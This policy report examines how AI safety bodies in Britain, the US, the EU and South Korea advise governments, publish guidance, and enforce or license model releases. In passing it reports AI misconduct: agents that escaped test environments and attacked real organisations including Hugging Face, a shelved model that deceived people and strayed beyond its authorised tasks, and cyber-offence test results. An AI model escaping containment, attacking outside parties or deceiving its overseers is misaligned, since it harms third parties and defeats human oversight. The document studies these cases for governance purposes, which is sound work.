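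Defenders of the process reply that good advice goes out of date more slowly than models do. For example, "Report the settings you used" will still be right when today's benchmarks are useless. The strongest version of this approach puts lasting principles in the main text and details that will go out of date, such as token limits, in an annex that staff can revise every few months. Publishing drafts early also helps, as the Network's use of AI 800-2 showed. NIST is also trying to speed up consensus standards by writing a "Zero Draft" on AI testing, which gives standards committees a starting text. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists this as one of six subjects on which outside organisations can work with the agency.

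Vague wording is a harder problem, because a company can comply without changing anything. The EU Code asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", but an inspector could hardly prove that a company lacks one. SB 53 makes a company describe how it sets danger thresholds but lets it choose them, so a company can write a weak framework and still follow it fully. Drafters have some reason to leave the method open, because a precise rule written in 2024 might have required tests that every model now passes. They can still require something checkable, as the Code does with its measurable tiers.

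In Britain the gap is partly political. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what the country's approach lacks, starting with a definition of harms and acceptable risks. Without that definition, AISI can tell a company how to measure a risk but not what level of risk is unacceptable.

Large companies also have the most influence over the text because they have the data and can pay staff to attend every meeting. In September 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, so the large companies do not all agree. But none of them represents the hospitals or small developers that the result would affect.

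Safety bodies cannot simply exclude the companies that train frontier models when they write guidance, because nobody else knows how those models are trained. Safety bodies can still let outsiders see who asked for what. NIST invited anyone to comment on AI 800-2 but did not plan to publish the replies, though people may be able to obtain them under disclosure laws. A better practice would be to publish every comment with the final text, say which changes staff made in response, and pay independent experts and smaller organisations for their time.

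Finally, readers may mistake a well-run measurement for evidence that a model is safe. A tester could follow every practice in AI 800-2 and report that a model completes 70 per cent of a set of attacks, with a proper margin of error. Following the practices makes that figure more trustworthy but does not make the model safer. NIST has tried to discourage this kind of mistake in a newer voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early scores, which come from a small number of tasks.

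Measurement is still worth standardising because regulators and buyers need results they can trust before they act on them. A purchasing rule could set a threshold in advance. For instance, a hospital could refuse to connect an agent to patient records if the agent obeys hidden instructions in more than one of 300 attempts, and require the supplier to repeat the test after every update.

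## Advising ministers and other parts of government

Safety bodies write guidance for companies, but their advice is for people in government who can spend money, change a law or call a chief executive. These people can use a test result only if someone explains how sure the testers are, what the result means outside the laboratory, which decision it affects and what each option would cost.

Good advice on a cyber result tends to have several authors, because testers can say how sure they are of the result but need others to supply the remaining information. In Britain, the NCSC knows what defences real networks have, and only the ministry that runs a service knows what repairs would cost.

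### A note to a minister

The note below is an illustration and was not written by AISI. It uses AISI's real results for Claude Mythos Preview as of April 2026, but the hospitals, costs and deadlines are imaginary.

> **To the health secretary: an AI model that could attack hospitals**
>
> Anthropic's new model can take over a small, poorly defended computer network by itself once someone has let it in. It succeeded in three of ten attempts on our simulated company network, where no earlier model had succeeded. We are sure the model can do this, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. We cannot say whether it would beat a well-defended network, because nobody was defending ours. Only selected companies can use the model today, but we expect criminals to have something as good within a year. The most exposed hospitals are the 40 that run old software and have nobody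 watching their networks at night. We need your decision by 1 May on three options. The first is to write to every hospital asking for faster repairs, which costs little, but the weakest hospitals lack the technicians to comply. The second is to send repair teams to the 40 hospitals for £20 million, which also protects them from ordinary criminals but delays the new patient-records system by six months. The third is to wait for our tests on defended networks in the autumn, which costs nothing now but uses up about half the time we expect to have before criminals get a similar model. We will revise this note if Anthropic changes the model or lets more people use it.

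The note leaves out token budgets and the names of the tests. It keeps "three of ten" because a minister who knows how few attempts there were will be less surprised if the next test gives six of ten. The forecast about criminals is the weakest sentence because it relies on the usual gap between closed and open models. Someone shortening the note for a busier reader is most likely to cut the sentence about what AISI cannot say.

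AISI's published account of these tests also ends with advice to install security updates, control who has access, and keep logs. Because this advice is for every organisation in the country, it is broader than what a minister needs and gives no options or costs.

### How advice reaches its readers

A private briefing is fast and can include secrets, but outsiders cannot check it and may never learn that it took place. Alerts to security agencies have similar benefits and drawbacks. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025), AISI's findings inform daily work with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. After an alert, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can warn the organisations at risk without disclosing which test prompted the warning.

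AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, used a more public channel in November 2026. They dated their letter to the prime minister 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. Publishing a warning makes it harder for a prime minister to claim later that nobody gave it. But officials who expect a letter to be published may write it for the public rather than for the prime minister.

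Burnham addressed parliament on the day the letter came out. AFP's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) summarised him as saying that the attack on the welfare ministry was "enabled using AI tools". In his office's version, he said only that the signs pointed that way. Caveats often disappear like this as people pass findings on.

Parliamentary committees can also ask a safety body for evidence. But in Britain, civil servants speak for their ministers at these hearings, so an AISI official cannot use one to disagree with government policy. A committee that wants a second opinion has to ask outside experts.

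AISI's most direct channel to ministers is a person who works for both. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, runs the taskforce.

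Someone who works at AISI and also advises the prime minister can explain a test result to him the same day and tell the testers what he needs to know next. But an adviser also helps to choose policy, and may be slow to notice results that make that policy look bad. The arrangement also depends on one person. When Leung stepped down, the government had not named a new adviser, and nothing requires the next one to know AISI's work as well as Leung did.

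### Published reports as advice

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 collected two years of test results for the public. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said the report covered only what AI systems could do in controlled tests. It was not meant to recommend policies, and it was not a prediction or "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". The factsheet from the same day said the report would inform policy decisions. It can do so, but somebody else has to work out what the test results mean for real people.

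The press release went further than the evidence in places. It described a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time AISI's experts needed to defeat a model's safeguards, but that figure comes from AISI's comparison of only two systems. It also said that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Seven months later, agents in an AISI test attacked real people and organisations. A minister who relied on the December press release in August would have been misinformed, so published advice needs a date after which readers should stop relying on it.

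Governments without a testing body of their own can turn to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations. Like AISI's report, it summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments, which probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to support the same text. But agreeing on a text of that length takes months, so a finance ministry that needs information about a model released last week will have to get it elsewhere.

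### From evidence to decision: Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its test results for the model within days. On 15 April, the UK's technology secretary and security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get certified under the government's basic security scheme and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings.

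Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, then wrote to operators of essential services. The letter, from Natalie Black, linked to AISI's results and the ministers' letter. Black told operators that Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's advice and would contact them to check on progress. By May, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risks and planning to brief banks, insurers and exchanges.

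These documents show that ministers used AISI's work, but not whether they would have spoken out without it. Anthropic's own announcement was alarming, and Kendall and Jarvis also mentioned that OpenAI was expanding a cyber programme. It is also unclear how many businesses took the steps requested in the letter.

The ministers' version lost some detail. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. AISI's published estimate, from February, was 4.7 months, and it applied only to the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. At four months, that length would grow eightfold in a year instead of sixfold. The ministers may have had a newer, unpublished figure, since Mythos Preview had exceeded the earlier trend. They also left out AISI's warning that its simulated networks had no defenders. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the limitations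 AISI had described, along with security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that early claims could overstate the immediate threat.

The omissions probably did little harm here, because a business should install its updates whether the doubling time is four months or five. The same omissions would matter more if a minister were deciding how much to spend, or whether to ask a company to hold back a model.

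American officials moved faster, mostly in private. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure that banks knew the risks and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had confirmed the meeting on television.

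Anthropic had disclosed that it was already discussing the model with the government. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". This inference is reasonable because Bessent could hardly have organised a response to the announcement on the same day without advance notice. If it is right, the first American warning came largely from the company's own evidence. It is unclear whether CAISI (now CAISSI) had tested the model by then.

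The link to later American decisions is weaker still. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described Mythos as a particular cause of alarm in Washington before the June order. The order came eight weeks after the announcement, which is consistent with a link, but officials had other reasons to act and disagreed among themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent's worries about the financial sector persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who then helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

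Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI played only a minor part when officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and its staff seem to have tested the model a few days earlier. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a contest between people with access to the president. CAISI's advice may have mattered more than outsiders can see, but nobody can trace the American decision to a government test the way they can with the British letter.

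### Where advice ends

Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. A model that finds software flaws is the clearest example, because defenders use it to fix the flaws and criminals use it to break in.

Suppose a government is choosing between a wide release of such a model and a release to selected defenders only. Its scientists estimate the effect over the next year, using these invented numbers:

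| | Serious attacks prevented | Extra attacks | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 45 | 0 to 50 | 45 fewer to 5 more |
| Selected defenders only | 20 | 2 to 10 | 18 fewer to 10 fewer |

At the midpoint of each range, wide release leads to 20 fewer attacks and restricted release to 14 fewer. A minister who cares about the average should choose wide release, but one who wants to be sure that attacks do not rise should choose restricted release. They could make these different choices while accepting every number in the table, and further testing would resolve the disagreement only if it narrowed the ranges considerably.

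The totals also don't show who benefits. The selected defenders would probably be large banks and software companies. A small hospital might wait months for the repairs, and it has little say in who is selected. Weighing its patients against a bank's customers is a political decision, and voters can remove a minister who makes it badly.

In April 2026 Anthropic, rather than a minister, decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, the company worked with the American government to offer the model to a small group of vetted companies for defence. That may well have been the right decision.

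Technical staff also make political choices, often without meaning to, when they decide which figures to report. If AISI told a minister only that a model "could succeed up to 65 per cent of the time", the top of its range, it would build its own caution into the number. Giving only the 30 per cent it measured would hide the chance of a higher success rate. Reporting the whole range leaves the choice with the minister. Ministers could help by saying in advance how much risk they will accept, which, as a Commons committee pointed out, Britain has not done. Without such a limit, each minister has to set one at short notice when a dangerous model appears.

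### CAISSI and the White House

Advice is useful only if the adviser can deliver bad news. In 2026 several events raised doubts about whether CAISSI could.

In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

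On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two unnamed former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

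The administration's case for the move is about coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where officials make decisions on AI. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Others quoted by ABC News thought the move could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's account of June supports the administration's argument about coordination, because a testing centre can't protect people if nobody consults it.

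Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that weakened agencies and the influence of outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. White House control could also lead readers to distrust sound findings. If CAISSI now found a serious danger in an Anthropic model, many readers would wonder whether the administration's quarrel with the company had influenced the finding.

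Members of both parties have complained about the missing reports. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter that publication helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary to explain the departures and the blocked reports. He also objected that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had ordered that research.

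The centre continued to publish some work after the June instruction, so ABC News's report that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too strong. NIST's list of the centre's output includes assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from after that instruction, and draft guidance from late November. But the public assessments still cover only Chinese models, so Americans cannot read their government's view of the models they are most likely to use.

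### What protects the advisers

Being close to the head of government does not by itself make a safety body less independent. Burnham's government is moving AISI into the prime minister's department, and few people have objected. A body's independence depends more on whether it can publish an unwelcome finding and whether its director would keep the job afterwards.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
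|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its duties | Ministers | The commerce secretary | The EU AI Act |
| Political superior | The prime minister's department | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The European Commission |
| Outside checks | Parliamentary committees | Congress | A scientific panel, the EU's courts and the European Parliament |

AISI relies mostly on custom. Its permanent staff are civil servants, whose code requires them to give ministers honest advice. It has published tests of American models and an embarrassing account of its own July incident. But AISI is a directorate of a ministry, according to its website, and no law guarantees its right to publish. A hostile minister could probably stop a report as easily as American officials did in June.

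The EU AI Office has firmer protection. Its powers come from a law that no single politician can change, its panel of independent scientists can issue an alert without the Commission's permission, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. However, the Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with Washington. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States could delay a case against an American company without changing any test results.

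The AI Security and Innovation Act, proposed in Congress, would put the American centre's existing role into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but an administration could still choose a compliant director and keep the results private. Two further rules would help more. One would give the director a fixed term, and the other would require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within 60 days or tell Congress why it was withholding it. Officials could still have paused the reports in June under the second rule, but they would have had to explain why.

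## Requiring changes and stopping releases

Neither AISI nor CAISSI can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The European Commission can keep one off the European market or order its developer to withdraw it, and the EU AI Office does the work behind those decisions. South Korea's science ministry can suspend an AI service that threatens safety. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had gone no further than asking companies for information, and the Korean ministry was postponing most enforcement until at least 2027.

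### A ladder of powers

The table lists the powers from weakest to strongest. In the EU column, the AI Office prepares a case and the Commission takes the formal decision.

| Power | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office | South Korea's science ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the rest of government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish findings or guidance | Yes | Yes, if its superiors agree | Yes | Yes |
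| Request information or access | Companies may refuse | Companies may refuse | Refusal can bring a fine | Refusing an inspection can bring a fine |
| Order changes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to 30 million won |
| Restrict or withdraw | No | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes, by suspending a service |
| License in advance | No | No | No | No |

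Ordering a company to withdraw a product ranks above fining it, because a rich company can pay a fine and keep selling. China comes closest to the top of this ranking. Companies there must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and the tests that come before registration deal heavily with political content.

South Korea's powers are weaker than they look in the table. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $21,000, including for a company that violates a corrective order. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign company may need a representative in the country once its revenue reaches 1 trillion won. For a company with that revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of it, a thousandth of the EU's top rate. The power to suspend a service therefore matters much more,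 although a company that ignored a suspension would apparently face the same fine. During the grace period, the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

A body with little legal power can still get companies to make changes, as the American centre did when OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within a day. Legal power matters when the change is expensive or the company disputes the finding.

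### How the EU can order changes and impose fines

The procedure has up to six steps, and the Commission can skip some of them.

1. The AI Office asks the company for documents and answers. Its reasons may come from an incident report or from the complaint and whistleblower tools that Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes.
2. If the answers are not enough, or the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do.
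3. The Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the company may offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and end the matter there.
4. The Commission can ask the company to take a particular measure, including withdrawing the model.
5. To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
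6. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Article 93* (text as amended to July 2026) sets out the grounds for the fourth step. The Commission can ask a company to meet its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, these are all requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine, so they work as orders.

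Article 93 requires an evaluation before an order to reduce a systemic risk, but not before an order to withdraw. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate and withdrawal is more drastic than a repair. The preamble to the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also gives companies the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts.

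The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Article 93 contains no such emergency power. The Commission added it in a regulation meant to settle procedure, so the first company to face such an order may well argue in court that the Commission exceeded its authority.

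The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15 per cent of annual turnover. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, gave misleading answers, refused access to a model or ignored an order under Article 93. When setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the offence was, how long it lasted and what the company had promised, including under the Code of Practice.

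For a large company, 3 per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. If a fifth of its sales are in Europe, a company that had to take all its models off the European market would lose sales equal to the maximum fine in about 55 days, so withdrawal is the stronger threat. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the model would normally stay off the market during the case unless the court ordered otherwise.

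The Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a usual limit of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly. Models that were on the market before August 2025 face full enforcement only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

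### The first EU inquiries

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the procedural rules from 10 August. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the Office. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

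He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. That summer, one of them had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An Anthropic model had separately broken into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

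By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

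By then the Commission had held its powers for 18 weeks, longer than OpenAI took to shelve one model and release its successor. Some of the delay is reasonable, because the first case will set precedents and the Commission has to win it in court. But in November three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. The groups also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

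### When the company decides

Without such powers, a release stops only if the developer stops it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

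This is good evidence that a company will sometimes make a significant sacrifice for safety. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have lowered the standard without breaking any agreement with the government. A company that made the opposite choice with a similar model might never have disclosed the test results.

The White House has tried to make company decisions more dependable through a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force in early December. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical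 controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31, receive the first report in 2028 and still have kept its promise.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which seems to work tolerably well, but the law requires those audits, a regulator inspects the auditors, and an executive who deceives them can go to prison. Under the accord, AI companies hire their auditors without any of these safeguards. The EU has stricter rules for outside experts who test models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider any contract between the expert and an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, so an auditor whom OpenAI hires this December would have trouble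 qualifying as independent next year.

### Proposed laws

Several governments are considering stronger powers, and the American proposals range from a narrow court order to a complete ban.

- **Anthropic's draft bill.** Politico published this confidential text in October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
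- **Rival bills in Congress.** Safety advocates called Anthropic's text weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, comes close to licensing. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a government testing programme.
- **A ban on superintelligence.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.
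- **British legislation.** The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. No such law is in force.
- **Australian legislation.** The government is preparing a law that would make risk assessments and incident reports compulsory, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reported. The same article noted that New York has started to register the companies its AI safety law will cover from next year.

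The American bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, which improves the chances of the stricter bills, but President Trump could veto them.

Anthropic's standard of proof would be very hard to meet. AISI could show a court that a model had taken over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. That is evidence of what the model can do, but "imminent" also requires evidence that somebody is about to use it, which a safety body would rarely have before a release. A standard such as "likely to cause serious harm if released as planned" would keep the independent judge and fit the evidence testers can produce.

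The ban's wording may have the opposite problem of covering too much. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that it would apply to existing systems. Supporters have a reason to base a ban on early warning signs, since a law that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But they would still need to define those signs by tests that a company could run on its own model before breaking the law.

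### Should a release need approval?

The case for licensing rests on five premises: some models could help people do severe harm soon after release; nobody can fully reverse a release; developers bear only part of the harm, so they will sometimes release too early; examiners can recognise a dangerous model before release; and preventing that harm is worth the delay.

The premise about severe harm is well supported for cyberattacks, because the best closed models now complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network in most attempts. The evidence on biological weapons mostly concerns knowledge and written instructions.

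A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours but cannot recall open weights after releasing them. Even if the developer withdraws a closed model, attackers will keep whatever they have already stolen.

Developers have an incentive to release early, although they also have reputations to protect. The cautious decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the premise that developers release too early. But one decision by one company is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to launch, and it does not change the incentive.

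The premise about recognising danger is the weakest, because tests can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. It is easy to defend refusing a licence because of a successful attack, but granting one after a failed attack is much riskier, and the public might take the licence as proof of safety.

Holding back safe models also does harm. Suppose developers want to release 100 models a year and five are dangerous. Examiners stop four of those but wrongly hold back 10 per cent of the 95 safe ones, or about nine and a half. The licence is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 2.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If examiners catch only two of the five, the threshold rises to about 4.8. The harm from a single successful attack on a hospital system could easily exceed either threshold, so even mediocre examiners might be worth having for the most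 dangerous kinds of model, though they would do more harm than good for ordinary products.

AI companies made a different case against compulsory testing in spring 2026, while the White House was drafting its executive order. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* summarised their arguments that testing would slow American innovation, help Chinese rivals that faced no such rule and set a precedent for government control over releases. The worry about China has a partial answer. A licence could apply to every company that sells in the country, and AISI put leading open models, most of them Chinese, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking. A 30-day review would take at most a month off that lead, and less if the developer kept working meanwhile. The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss, because a government that can refuse a licence for safety reasons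 can also delay one to punish a company it dislikes.

Licensing therefore seems justified for the small class of models that exceed a published threshold for dangerous capability, especially those whose weights the developer plans to publish. The law could let a release go ahead automatically if the authority had not objected within 30 days, which would limit the harm that slow or vindictive officials could do. For other closed models, a power to halt a release quickly would probably provide most of the protection with less burden.

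### Should the testers also enforce?

The main argument for keeping the two jobs apart is that a company may tell a research institute about a weakness it would hide from a body able to fine it. If a regulator had joined OpenAI's weekly meetings with AISI in 2025, the company's lawyers would probably have come too. The EU experience fits this argument, since the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. But those documents concerned embarrassing incidents, while AISI was helping to improve a product, so the comparison does not show how much the power to fine mattered.

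Access that depends on trust is also easy to lose, as AISI found during its 17 days without new American models. A regulator could at least have set a deadline and threatened a penalty.

The shortage of experts is a reason for one body to both test models and regulate them. Few people can attack a frontier model's safeguards well, and two agencies would compete for them. A regulator without engineers would also have to accept the testers' interpretation of every result. The EU already divides some of this work. In September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the Commission enforces the Act on such models.

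A single body is also faster, because its testers can take a result directly to the colleagues who decide whether to require changes or stop a release. Separate bodies need a formal handover, which could take weeks while each checks the other's work. A legal deadline for the handover would remove most of that delay.

Capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee, is a danger under either arrangement, especially for testers who also help companies improve their safeguards. If a separate agency decides on penalties and sees the raw test results, it can notice when the testers have become lenient. If one body does both jobs, only the courts can notice this, and they see only the cases that end in a decision.

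Accountability is another reason to separate the tester from the regulator. The Commission investigates a company, judges the evidence and sets the fine, and the company gets an independent judge only on appeal. With a separate tester, the company could challenge the test before the regulator relied on it. But separation would also make it harder to assign blame after a disaster, because each agency could say the other should have acted.

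On paper, South Korea has separated the work of its safety institute from investigations and fines. The contents list of its AI Basic Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) puts the institute in Article 12, investigations in Article 40 and fines in Article 43.

Keeping the tester separate from the regulator looks better on balance, provided the tester must refer serious findings. AISI could keep most of what it learned confidential, but it would have to tell the regulator within two days if a model crossed a published danger threshold and the developer still planned to release it. Companies would know in advance which findings would reach the regulator. The regulator would need perhaps a dozen engineers of its own to question the results, which would be a small duplication of AISI's staff.

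### Three hard cases

#### A model used only inside its developer

AISI and CAISSI can examine an internal model only if the company offers it. The EU's position is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the summer's two incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers doubted that the Act covers them, because both happened during tests.

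The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the agents attacked real organisations. The companies could reply that they never intended to test outside a sealed environment. That reply would be weaker if an agent was running on a model its company already sold.

Even if the Commission wins, it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market, so it would have to order better containment instead. A licence for releases would not cover internal use either. For example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not by itself prevent its staff from using the model. A law that covers internal use would have to apply from the start of training or from the first day that employees gave the model real work.

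#### A published open-weight model

The Commission can fine a developer and order it to stop distributing a model's weights, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded. After publication, the useful powers are the least coercive ones. A safety body can still test the model, warn hospitals and banks about what it can do, and help them fix the flaws it is likely to exploit.

The stronger powers should be used before publication. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to release the weights, but a company has 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Only the emergency route would have been fast enough, and the Commission would have needed early evidence that Z.ai was breaking the Act. A fine after the release could still influence the company's next one.

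#### A foreign developer

The European Commission applies its rules to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This works well against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have European customers to lose. South Korea's requirement for a local representative serves a similar purpose by giving officials someone in the country who must answer them.

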